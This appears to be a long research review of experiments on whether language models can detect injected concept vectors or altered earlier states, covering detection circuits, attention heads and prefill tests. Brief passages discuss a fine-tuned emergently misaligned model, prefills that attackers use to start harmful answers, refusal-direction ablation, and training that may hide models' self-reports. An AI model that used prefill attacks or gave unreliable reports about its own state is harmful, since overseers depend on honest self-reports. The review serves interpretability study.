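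The answers to four questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, they shifted more than the answer to the question about the injection did. An injection can therefore shift answers that the model is already unsure of. But with the correct description and the introspection document, the answer about the injection shifted by 39.1 points from 0.8 percent, where the model was already sure of its answer.

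They also replaced each concept vector with random noise of the same length. Across 16 of the prompts, noise raised "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1. Under one prompt, the vague description with the poetic text, however, noise raised it by 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for concept vectors. The size of a disturbance therefore explains little of the effect, because the disturbance also has to be in a direction that the model's later layers respond to.

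### The fade in the last layers

After an injection, the signal for "yes" is very strong just before the last layers, where it drops sharply. At its peak, the probability of "yes" is close to 100 percent. Information about which concept was injected follows a similar pattern, peaking at layers 61 and 62.

In the curves from vgel's early write-up, "yes" also rises between layers 52 and 62 without an injection, though by less. The last layers therefore remove false alarms too, and are not simply suppressing a correct detection. The readings come from the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to an intermediate layer. This method can mislead, as vgel warns, because earlier layers don't necessarily encode an answer in the form that the scoring step requires.

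Pearson-Vogel and colleagues give three possible causes for the fade: training from human feedback that discourages claims of self-awareness, ideas about AI assistants that the model absorbed from its original training text, and a default to cautious answers on unfamiliar questions. Their experiments don't distinguish between these, so if the assistant answers "no" to the question at turn 20, that is weak evidence that its later layers have no access to the earlier state.

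### Larger models

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated the tests on two larger models, using three vectors per concept instead of ten. The table shows the average accuracy with the correct description of the injection.

| Model | No document | Introspection document |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The document had the opposite effect on Llama. It raised Llama's false alarm rate to 97 percent, which implies that the probability of a "yes" was only about 73 percent when there was an injection. The injection still affected the answer, but it made "yes" less likely. Without the document, Llama did better than either Qwen model.

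In Qwen2.5-72B, other documents helped about as much as the one on introspection, so its content was probably not why it helped. The correlation between sensitivity and concept information was weak in both larger models, at 0.19 and 0.23, and not statistically significant. All three models showed the fade in the last layers. The altered cache influences the answer across models, but how it does so and which prompt reveals the effect vary too much for one model's results to predict another's.

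### Altering a disposition

"Cat" and "bread" are topics, whereas the sleeping-pill conversation involves a change in how the assistant tends to respond. In an exploratory experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried something closer to this using emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more broadly. They used a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that other researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code.

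They altered the first turn in two ways. In the first, they compared the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on a set of harmful requests, extracted the main direction of difference and injected it like a concept vector. In the second, the fine-tuned model processed the first turn and filled the cache, then the original model took over for the question, with nothing injected. The second method resembles an operator changing the weights mid-conversation but keeping the cache.

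On average, the vector raised "yes" to the question about an intervention by 2.0 percentage points, and swapping the model raised it by 0.8. Answers to the opinion questions moved far more, by 16.6 and 11.9 points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore don't count the result as detection, although vgel had announced in an early write-up that the model could introspect when temporarily swapped for the fine-tuned one. With the poetic description and no document, however, the vector raised "yes" by 32.9 points and the control answers by only 0.7. This is one outlier among many combinations of prompt and method, so it needs to be replicated before it can count as strong evidence.

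The result is a reason not to assume that findings about topics also hold for dispositions, but it doesn't show that models cannot detect a change of disposition. The researchers did not verify that their vector captured misalignment and not some other effect of the fine-tuning. In the swap, the original model's heads also had to read keys and values produced by slightly different weights. The researchers also asked the model about an unspecified concept, though a question about its own conduct might have suited the change better.

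### Detecting without naming

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald ran Lindsey's test on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts, and they base their case for anomaly detection on the results. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 percent of coherent replies and Llama in 31.7 percent. Qwen had no false alarms in 30 control trials, and Llama had none in 50. But neither model named the right concept in more than 14 percent of replies at any layer.

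Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other wrong guesses tended to be common words for concrete, pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a mechanism with access to the content would produce near misses, but these guesses look more like defaults.

The way they graded the answers weakens that argument. They told the grader to be very lenient and to accept anything in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "cold" for "snow". Near misses therefore counted as correct, so the remaining wrong guesses were bound to look unrelated. Still, the low rate of correct answers already includes the near misses, so access to the content was poor even by this lenient standard.

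Three further experiments don't depend on the wrong guesses. In one, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the assistant's fixed "Ok" with the name of the concept, so that it said "Bread." for no apparent reason. This increased correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4. Without an injection, the odd word never led either model to report one, so the models probably didn't detect injections by inferring them from the transcript.

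In the second experiment, they stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less, at least when the injection was at layer 50 or above. In the third, they found that wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. Plausibly, the model first detects that something is abnormal, and the continuing injection then gradually makes it more likely to say the right word.

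Some of the "yes" answers may also come from a readiness to accept whatever the prompt suggests. In a variant of the test, Lederman and Mahowald injected a concept into Qwen and asked it whether another model, shown in a quoted conversation, had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" about the other model as often as it did about itself. Even at a layer where it did so less often, Qwen under a strong injection claimed to feel hands in 29 percent of replies and agreed in 16.3 percent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen always detected actual injections more often than that in these settings.

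In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald treated the gap between Qwen's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence of direct access. They later withdrew this reading because the prompt about another model was much longer. When they wrote equally long prompts about Qwen itself, reports at the early layers became rare there too. With a short prompt about another model, reports became far more common, though often still less common than those about Qwen itself.

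They also say that the list test in the cache experiment shows that the effects of an injection persist, but not that the model recognises them as effects of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, but reply that detecting an anomaly cannot by itself explain how a model picks the right concept out of nine, and that they found at least 0.52 bits of concept information under every prompt. They grant, however, that an anomaly detector together with a persisting concept could produce both of their results.

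The persisting concept could affect the answer through simple topic matching. If the cached entries from the first turn contain a feature for programming, an attention head that finds the list item most related to the earlier conversation will favour "programming" and its number. Such heads are useful for ordinary multiple-choice questions. One could check for this by showing the model the same list and asking it to pick any item. If the injection increased the model's preference for the concept as much as before, the list test would measure a general influence on the model's choices rather than an answer to a question about its state.

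### Telling an injection from a prompt

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel raise a different objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In Lindsey's test, the statements "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the test cannot show which of the two a report tracks. To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which they altered no activations but began the prompt with lines claiming, for example, that the model was obsessed with a certain concept and had to mention it in every reply.

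When the models could report only an injection or nothing, they often wrongly reported an injection when given the pushy prompt. Gemma-3-27B, for example, reported an injection in 48.5 percent of trials with the pushy prompt, compared with 10.9 percent of trials with a real injection and none of the control trials.

Singh and colleagues then added a third possible answer, manipulation of the prompt. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B with the wording closest to Lindsey's.

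| What the researchers did | Answer: nothing | Answer: injection | Answer: prompt manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pushed the concept in the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, Llama was almost as likely to blame the prompt as to report an injection. After the pushy prompt, it named the prompt as the cause in only 27.7 percent of trials, even though it could read the prompt. When Llama reported any intervention, it chose "injection" more often after a real injection (52 percent) than after the pushy prompt (38 percent), but results varied so much between concepts that the difference may mean little. The other models that had passed the simpler test also failed this one, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity.

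Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that a prompt also changes hidden states. A model told that it is obsessed with sushi has unusual activations related to sushi. If it then reports an injected thought about sushi, it may be reading its state correctly and be wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues similarly allow in a footnote that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where they came from.

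The two studies also got different results for Qwen2.5-72B. In the tests by Singh and colleagues, the model almost never reported an intervention. In the cache experiment, its accuracy was close to chance without a document but between 79 and 94 percent with any of the five documents. Since the prompts, the injections and the methods of measuring the answers all differed, a failure to detect injections in one set-up is only weak evidence about what the same model can do in another.

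The objection limits what we can conclude from a "yes", but the main result of the cache experiment still holds. A pushy prompt changes the text as well as the activations, so a model could notice it by reading. In the cache experiment, the transcript was the same in both conditions, so whatever the model registered, whether "an injection", "an anomaly" or "a lot of programming", came from the altered activations of the first turn.

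### Using an earlier state without comparing it

These experiments settle half of the question about turn 20. They show that a later token can use an earlier state that the text does not reveal, and that this can change what the model says about itself. A model that could only reread its words would have given the same answer with and without the injection. The first of the four conditions for a comparator holds for injected concepts, because a trace of the earlier state remained in the cache and later layers could read it.

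vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, in a summary for the forum LessWrong, go a step further. If models can detect injected concepts, they write, it stands to reason that models can also access the activations that occur naturally. For access in the plain sense this is certainly true, since attention reads such activations at every token. It is less certain that models can report on them. The vectors in the cache experiment were strong enough to make the model talk about cats unprompted when applied during writing, and they covered a whole message. A gradual loss of caution may leave a much fainter trace. Lindsey also points out that models never encounter injections in training, so their responses may misrepresent what they can do in more natural situations.

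The cache experiment doesn't require the model to compare its earlier state with its present one, which is the other half of the question. With the correct description, the prompt's question is whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. A model can answer by reading the earlier state alone. An anomaly detector can also answer, by detecting that the first turn's activations don't fit a message about an interpretability experiment.

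The model might not need to attend to the altered entries when it answers. It already attends to them while processing the second message, so its state at "The answer is" may contain enough of the concept to produce a "yes". The answer would then be a report on the model's present state, although the information came from the earlier one.

The two-by-two design would help distinguish these cases, but none of the four studies used it or asked about a change between turns. They asked whether a thought was present, and more of the same thought in the second turn would, if anything, make a "yes" more likely.

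Lederman and Mahowald's experiment with the shortened injection offers some indirect evidence. The question and the reply carry the same vector when the injection runs through the whole exchange, but not when it stops at the end of the question. A comparator that checks the reply against the question should therefore respond more to the shortened injection. But Lederman and Mahowald found that detection was about equal in the two cases or slightly more frequent with the continuous injection, except at layer 80. This counts against a comparator of that kind in Qwen3-235B. It doesn't exclude one that uses the message before the question as its baseline, because that message had no injection in either case. The prompt's question was also about an injection, not a change, so the model may have had a comparator that played no part in its answer.

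## Locating and ranking altered positions, and the circuits behind the reports

A model that is biased towards answering "yes" after an injection can pass a yes-or-no test, but this bias doesn't help it locate the injection. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on both whether there was an injection and where it was.

For the yes-or-no question, they added a concept vector at the tokens of one short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought in that sentence. Without an injection, "no" scored 3.96 higher than "yes", which makes "no" about 52 times as probable. After an adjustment for the model's usual preference, the strongest injection in the lowest layer gave an apparent detection accuracy of 97.3 percent, but this came from the general bias towards "yes" that *Introspection Fine-Tuning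 (IFT)* also found in this model. The injection raised "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999. On average, the shift from the strongest injection in the lowest layer was too small to change the answer to the detection question, since "no" still scored 0.77 higher than "yes".

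### One sentence among ten

Hahami and colleagues then listed ten sentences and injected the vector into one of them. They prefilled a reply in which the model claimed to have detected an injected thought, stopped just before the sentence number, and read the model's scores for the numbers 1 to 10. Each sentence was altered in turn, so always choosing the same number would be right in 10 percent of trials. A bias towards saying "yes" could not raise accuracy, because the prefilled reply already claimed a detection. Accuracy was 88 percent with the vector in layer 2 (counting from 0), 76 percent in layer 3 and 65 percent in layer 4, but no better than chance from layer 11 upward.

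In another task, the researchers injected the same vector into two sentences at different strengths, and the model had to pick the sentence with the stronger injection. They ran every pair again with the strengths swapped, which cancels any preference for one sentence or number. For injections at layer 3 with strengths of 3 and 7, the model was right in 83 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For injections in layers 15 to 30, it averaged 47 percent.

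With strengths of 2 and 6, accuracy at layer 3 was 73 percent, although the gap is 4 in both pairs. A circuit that depended only on the difference in strength should do equally well on both. The difference in accuracy is only weak evidence against such a circuit, because the internal signal it compares may not grow in proportion to injection strength.

### Why only early injections worked

To trace the signal, Hahami and colleagues injected a vector at layer 2 in one of five sentences. For every head, they measured how attention from the last position changed compared with a run without an injection. In layer 3, attention rose most towards the altered sentence in all 32 heads on every trial. For heads in the top layers, this happened in only 37 percent of trials, compared with 20 percent expected by chance.

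These figures overstate what the model could tell from an attention head, because the researchers could compare against a run without an injection and the model could not. Attention to a sentence can rise far above its usual value and still be lower than attention to another sentence.

The model formed its answer gradually. When the researchers applied the model's final scoring step to intermediate layers, the correct number ranked first in 28 percent of trials at layer 4, 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20. The disturbance in the residual stream faded from layer to layer. The researchers conclude that a late injection leaves too few layers for the model to form an answer before the disturbance is gone.

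A shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation. The model has 32 layers, so an injection at layer 11 still has 20 layers above it, and the early injection reached 72 percent with only 18. The model may depend on particular low layers to detect the disturbance, and a later injection would miss them. The later vectors were also weaker relative to the residual stream, because the researchers gave them a fixed length while the stream usually grows towards the top. But in the ten-sentence task, even much higher strengths didn't make up for injecting late.

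### Ten words and the option "none"

Because "yes" was prefilled, we can't tell whether the model would have reported anything by itself. Zou, Sun and colleagues address this question in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. Their prompt lists ten labeled words and explains that a researcher may have added a concept vector at one of them. The model has to answer with a label or "none". The text is the same in every condition, and only the scores for the first token of the answer are used, so the model can't reread its own answer.

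The labels were digits, letters and number words, each in normal and shuffled order. The table shows results for digits in normal order and averages over all six sets.

| Model | Altered word found, digits | Random vector found, digits | Altered word found, average | "None" when nothing was altered, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 0.8% | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 6.7% | 44.3% | 62.8% |
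| Gemma-3-12B | 84.2% | 0.0% | 66.0% | 87.8% |

All three models did far better than chance, but the labels mattered a lot. With shuffled digits, Llama named a position in 26 of 30 prompts where nothing had changed.

The results also come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues screened a large vocabulary, kept the 300 concepts that the models located best, then tested 100 of them with new prompts. For a sample of low-ranking concepts, accuracy with digits was 2 percent in Qwen, 21 percent in Llama and 18 percent in Gemma. The vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they altered, very unlike the gradual loss of caution in the sleeping-pill conversation. The best injection layer was layer 3 in Qwen and layer 0 in the other two, much as in the ten-sentence task.

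An injection that early resembles a change of word. To check whether an out-of-place word would produce the same answers, the researchers replaced a listed word with the concept's name and injected nothing. The models then pointed to the replaced word in only 1 to 11 percent of trials.

Random vectors of the same length didn't make the models name a position more often than no injection did. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. The result rules out a detector that responds only to the size of a disturbance. It doesn't rule out one that responds to unusual activity only along directions the model normally uses, since most random directions would miss these. The comparison was also uneven, because only the concepts had passed a screening.

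### Gate heads and router heads

Zou and colleagues then used activation patching to look for the attention heads that produce the answer. They ran the model twice on the same prompt, once with an injection and once without, and copied the outputs of attention heads at the last position of the prompt from one run into the other.

An optimiser searched the middle layers for a group of 32 heads that, when copied together, changed whether the model named any position. The researchers call these gate heads. To find the heads that determine which position the model names, which they call router heads, they replaced one head at a time and recorded the drop in accuracy. Only one or two heads stood out in each model, in a single later layer (layer 24 of 36 in Qwen, 17 of 32 in Llama and 29 of 48 in Gemma).

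The table shows how often each model named a position, right or wrong, after different replacements.

| Run and replacement | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injection, nothing replaced | 62% | 75% | 76% |
| Injection, gate heads from the clean run | 19% | 39% | 19% |
| Injection, gate heads from the clean run, router heads from an injected run | 24% | 46% | 26% |
| No injection, nothing replaced | 11% | 37% | 12% |
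| No injection, gate heads from an injected run | 42% | 69% | 63% |
| No injection, router heads from an injected run, gate heads clean | 14% | 43% | 10% |

Restoring the gate heads to their clean outputs makes the model mostly answer "none", even if the router heads still carry the location. Copying the gate heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean run makes the model name a position even though nothing was injected. The optimiser selected one group of heads for suppressing reports and another for producing them, and in each model these groups share only 16 to 18 of their 32 heads. The groups are best seen as samples from a larger set of heads with similar functions.

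In a crossed intervention, the researchers took the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The model named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent. In another test, they injected at one word and forced the router heads to attend to a different word's position. Qwen then named the new position in 63 percent of trials and the injected position in 2 percent. For Llama, the figures were 70 and 4 percent. The effect was weaker in Gemma, at 36 and 28 percent.

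The router heads attend to the token after the altered one, which in this prompt is almost always the word "TOKEN", introducing the next item. A plausible reason is that the ten listed words differ from one another, whereas the words after them are identical, so a trace of the injection stands out more there. The trace has to reach that next token first, and if heads in low layers carry it there, injections at later layers would come too late. This might also explain the results with ten sentences, though neither study tested it.

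### What the gate heads respond to

A gate head's attention score for a position can change because the key at that position has changed or because the query has. Zou and colleagues split the change in the score at position $t$ into these two parts:

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta K_t \, q^{I} + K_t^{0}\, \Delta q}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $K_t^{0}$ is the key in the clean run, $q^{I}$ is the query in the injected run, $\Delta$ marks the difference between the runs, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. Removing the part that comes from the changed keys lowered Gemma's accuracy from 84 to 58 percent, while removing the part from the changed query lowered it only to 83 percent. Removing the key part also lowered accuracy more in the other two models, though the gaps were smaller. So the gate heads mostly apply their usual query to keys that the injection has altered.

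The heads also copy altered values, and this has a much larger effect. Removing the change from the values lowered accuracy to 14 percent in Gemma and from 48 to 4 percent in Qwen, but only from 69 to 54 percent in Llama.

Concepts that the models located well changed the keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as concepts they located badly. But the change lined up better with the query, so the attention score at the right position changed 1.8 to 5.3 times as much. Whether a model notices a disturbance thus depends heavily on how well the change in the keys lines up with its heads' queries. A large drop in caution could therefore go unnoticed if it changed the keys in a direction that didn't line up with these queries.

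### Features that hold back a "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied the yes-or-no version of the question in Gemma-3-27B. They used Lindsey's prompt and injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model detected an injection in about 39 percent of trials and never reported one in the control trials.

No single attention head mattered much, and removing the effect of a whole attention layer changed little. The feedforward part of layer 45 mattered most. Resetting its output to the average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. It was also the only component whose output, when copied into a run without an injection, made the model report injections clearly more often.

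To see what this part computes, the researchers used transcoders, separately trained stand-ins that break a feedforward computation into many features, each of which responds to a more recognisable pattern. Some of these features, called "gate" features, push the answer towards "no". They are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the injection gets stronger. When the researchers restored the most important gate features to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying the reduced activity into runs without an injection produced false reports in up to 25.1 percent of trials. Removing the features that most directly promote "yes" had no real effect. The model therefore says "yes" mainly because something has switched off its default "no".

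The features that suppress the "no" answer, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, lie mostly in the layers just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each becomes more active as an injection moves the state further in a particular direction. For "granite", some respond to geological terms and others to interjections and informal transitions in text. Removing a few had little effect on detection, but removing all of them roughly doubled the activity of the main gate feature.

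The gate feature's activity falls whether the researchers add a vector or subtract it. For 23.3 percent of pairs of well-detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the researchers added the difference between the two vectors and when they added its opposite. A simple push towards "yes" along one direction can't produce this pattern, because reversing the push should reverse its effect. However, a circuit like this registers a departure from normal but not its sign, so on its own it couldn't indicate whether the assistant in the sleeping-pill conversation had become more cautious or less.

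### Where the circuit comes from

The base version of Gemma, which had learned only to continue text, reported injections in about 40 percent of trials with an injection and 42.3 percent of control trials. Its main gate feature also responded much less to injections. Macar and colleagues traced the change in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy of the model after each training stage. After fine-tuning on example replies, the model still didn't report injections more often when there was one than when there wasn't. It first did so after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another.

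They then repeated this stage under different conditions. With ordinary preference pairs, the detection rate rose to 14.4 percentage points above the false alarm rate. When they shuffled the labels for the better and worse replies, the gap was only 0.6 points. When they trained on the better replies alone, the detection rate was 13.5 points below the false alarm rate. The topic of the training data made little difference. Learning to contrast replies seems to be enough to produce the ability as a by-product, but the researchers did not find out how.

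Other training may hide a model's ability to detect injected concepts. Removing the direction in activation space that leads Gemma to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent at a lower injection strength, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Adding one trained vector to the activations throughout raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts, without any false alarms. Like the fade in the last layers, these results are a reason to doubt a model's report that it detected nothing.

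### Detecting and naming

Naming an injected concept requires a simpler mechanism than detecting it, because an active concept can lead directly to the model outputting its word. In Gemma-3-27B, detection worked best for injections in the middle layers, while naming kept improving for injections in later layers. Restoring the gate features cut detection by about three quarters. When Macar and colleagues began the model's response with a claim that it had detected an injection, restoring those features reduced correct naming only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models often detect an injection and then name the wrong concept.

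### How the two circuits fit together

In both circuits, the signal for whether to report is separate from the content of the report. That content is a position in Zou and colleagues' task and a concept in Macar and colleagues' task.

Both studies use the word "gate", but for different parts of the model. Zou and colleagues' gates are attention heads that help produce a report when they carry traces of an injection, while Macar and colleagues' gates are features in the feedforward parts that prevent a report while they are active. Some of this difference follows from the tasks. In the ten-word task, the vector is at one earlier token, and only attention can carry its trace to the position where the model answers. In Lindsey's set-up, the vector is still present while the model answers, so the feedforward parts can respond to it there.

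The two circuits could be successive steps of one process, in which heads bring in evidence from earlier tokens and feedforward features then turn off the default "no". Neither study tests this. Zou and colleagues did not examine the feedforward parts, and Macar and colleagues say the role of attention remains unclear. Running the ten-word task on Gemma-3-27B would test whether copying the gate heads lowers the activity of the gate features. The ten-word circuit is more relevant to the question about turn 20 because the altered state lies in the past. As in the cache experiments, a trace at an earlier position can determine the answer, and the ten-word study identifies heads that carry the trace.

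### Which representations can reach a report

Most of what a state contains may never be available for a report. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part that is, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change in the residual stream at one position affects the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged this over a thousand prompts:

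$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining this matrix with the model's final scoring step gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that token now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues compare them to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, a small store of information that many processes can read.

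The researchers split ordinary concept vectors into a part made up of workspace directions and a remainder. The workspace part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of a vector's variance. They scaled the two parts to the same length, injected each over the user's message, and prefilled the model's response with a claim that it had detected a thought. The workspace part made the model name the concept nearly as often as pure workspace directions did. The remainder produced few such reports, even at several times the strength, and these almost disappeared when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the workspace in later layers.

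A small group of heads passes workspace content from one position to another. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off the top 1 percent of these heads, the model's rate of reporting injected concepts fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. The workspace lies between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. The router heads (53 to 67 percent) and layer 45 of Gemma-3-27B (73 percent) fall within this range, but these are different models, so the match is only suggestive.

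Some comparisons don't need the workspace. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage with a French sentence in it, and the researchers replaced the workspace direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for the passage's language, the model answered French, but it still correctly said yes when asked whether the passage switched languages. The model can register a mismatch between two stretches of text even when the workspace misrepresents one of them. A model may therefore detect a change in its state even if it can't name what changed.

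The timing of a question also matters. In another test, the model read a question and then a passage that led up to an adjective. When the question asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the label "adjective" did not appear in the workspace. When the question asked for the part of speech, the label appeared at three positions in the passage. A question at turn 20 comes too late to have this effect on turn 2, because the cache entries for turn 2 no longer change. The caution score may have shaped the refusal at turn 2 without being in a form that the model can easily report. Later layers would then have to convert it when they read it. An injected concept doesn't require this extra step because part of it is already in the workspace.

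### Whether choosing a position is a comparison

An attention head can find the altered word without any record of that word's state before the injection, and without representing "before" or "now". Suppose a head gives each of the ten positions a score of 0, so each gets 10 percent of the weight. If an injection raises one score to 3, that position gets $e^3/(e^3+9) \approx 69$ percent, and the head copies its label into the answer. The head's learned matrices determine what counts as unusual, and because the weights must sum to 100 percent, raising one position's score reduces the weight on the others.

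Because of the competition, a router head points somewhere even if nothing has changed, so the model needs separate gate heads to determine whether the result is worth reporting.

Choosing the stronger of two injections is closer to a comparison. If a head attends only to two sentences with scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, the weight on the first is

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

Scores of 3 and 1 give a weight of 0.88, and so do scores of 5 and 3, because the weight depends only on the difference between the scores. This is the formal property that a comparator needs, so in this limited sense the 83 percent result may well involve a comparison. But it compares two earlier positions with each other, not with the state from which the model answers.

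The same competition could compare past and present, since a head can attend to its own position. Suppose a head at "cautious" in turn 20 attends only to "pharmacist" and to its own position, using the caution scores as attention scores. The past position gets 88 percent of the weight if caution has fallen from 3 to 1, 50 percent if it hasn't changed, and 12 percent if it has risen from 1 to 3. If the two values are marked as "earlier" and "now", later layers could read off the direction of the change. Unlike the toy comparator, this circuit doesn't need a neuron to subtract the scores. But it would have to ignore thousands of other positions, and no experiment so far has included the answering position among the candidates.

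### A difference that neither run contains

The crossed intervention with gate and router heads suggests a way to apply the two-by-two design to individual heads. The researcher runs the model twice on the same text. In run A, the researcher sets the caution score to 3 both at turn 2 and in the activations from which the model answers. In run B, both scores are 1. The researcher then takes the outputs of the heads that carry the past score in run A and combines them with the present score from run B. A comparator should report that the assistant has become less cautious, although caution did not drop in either original run.

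The researcher could then search the later layers for an activation that tracks the difference. It should be the same for a fall from 3 to 1 as for a fall from 5 to 3, and should change sign or be replaced by another activation when caution rises. Copying that activation alone into run A should change the answer from "no change" to "less cautious". None of the gate heads, router heads or gate features has passed such a test, and neither have the "concordance heads" that Lindsey proposes for checking a reply against an earlier intention.

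## Checking a reply against the intention that preceded it

Lindsey proposed concordance heads to explain how Claude models judge whether they meant to say a word in their own reply. The experiment uses a prefill, which is text that someone else places in the assistant's turn. Attackers use prefills to start a harmful answer, hoping the model will continue it, and Anthropic trains its models to resist this.

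### A word the model did not choose

In each trial, the user shows the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks which word comes to mind. Lindsey fills in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually apologises and calls it an accident.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the vector for "bread" added at the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. The model claimed more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In one example, it found its own explanation odd and took the claim back.

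The full experiment used 50 random pairs of a sentence and a word, with injections at five strengths and in layers throughout the model. Claude Sonnet 4 judged from the first 20 tokens of each answer whether the model claimed to have intended the word. A claim still counted if the model later withdrew it, so the results describe the model's first reaction.

Lindsey ran two controls to narrow down the cause. One was to inject the vector for a different random word at the sentence, to check whether any disturbance would make the model more agreeable. The other was to inject the matching vector only at the user's follow-up question, after the prefilled word. This did not produce a similar effect, so a general pull towards bread while answering isn't enough to cause it.

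In Opus 4.1, injection had the largest effect slightly past the middle of the model. It had no effect at two thirds of the depth, where the injected-thought test worked best. Apologies dropped most in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the other Claude models showed some drop. Lindsey compared the models by their best result over all layers and strengths. With 50 pairs per setting, the best of many settings can look several percentage points better than the baseline by chance, so a small effect in one of the other models may be noise.

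### Reading the words and the injected concept separately

An injection could have damaged the model's reading of the sentence so that it could find only "bread" there. Lindsey therefore checked that the model could still repeat the sentence, as in the experiment where models either repeated a sentence or named the word they were thinking about.

That experiment also used 50 sentence-word pairs. A pair counted as a success only if the model repeated the sentence exactly and named the right word. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the named word to the closest of ten options, so guessing the word would be right 10 percent of the time. Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

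The layer rule makes this less surprising. An injection two thirds of the way up leaves the keys and values of all lower layers unchanged, so heads there can still copy the sentence, while heads above the injection can read "bread". Lindsey suggests this explanation and also that the same layers may hold the words and the concept in different directions. In either case, a later token can read the text and the injected concept separately, although they share the same positions.

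### Recomputing the answer or consulting a stored one

To judge whether it meant to say "bread", the model has to estimate how likely it was to say it. The cache can't settle the matter directly, because an undisturbed cache is the same whoever wrote the text. Suppose that half of all replies are prefilled with a word drawn evenly from a list of 50, and that the model itself would have said a given word from the list with probability $p$. The probability that the word is a prefill is then

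$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + p}$$

The probability that a word was prefilled is 99.5 percent if the model gave it a probability $p$ of 0.0001, and about 4 percent if $p$ is 0.44. A prefilled word that the model would probably have chosen is therefore nearly impossible to catch, and a rare word that the model sampled itself looks like a prefill.

Lindsey contrasts two ways the model could estimate this likelihood. It could ignore its earlier prediction and use the sentence to recompute what it would have said, or it could consult a stored intention, meaning a representation of the predicted word that it formed before the reply. The cache never stores the finished probabilities, so the possibilities range from rereading only the raw words to consulting a nearly finished prediction.

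The injection result rules out a check that uses only entries from below the injected layer. The injection doesn't change those entries, so they would still represent a sentence about a painting, and the model would disown "bread". Lindsey takes the result as a sign that Opus 4 and 4.1 refer to cached predictions.

But the altered entries are still in the cache when the user asks the question. If the model recomputes what the sentence brings to mind, it can read those entries and arrive at "bread" again. A stored intention would lead to the same answer, because the position just before the reply had also attended to the altered sentence. Both explanations therefore predict what Lindsey found.

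Editing the two places separately could tell them apart. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the prefilled word "bread".

| Where the cache carries "bread" | Stored intention | Recomputation from the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence and position before the reply | "I meant it" | "I meant it" |
| Sentence only | "It was an accident" | "I meant it" |
| Position before the reply only | "I meant it" | "It was an accident" |

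Lindsey's experiment covers only the first row. Testing the other two would also require controlling the entries at the prefilled word, because those entries take in information from both places.

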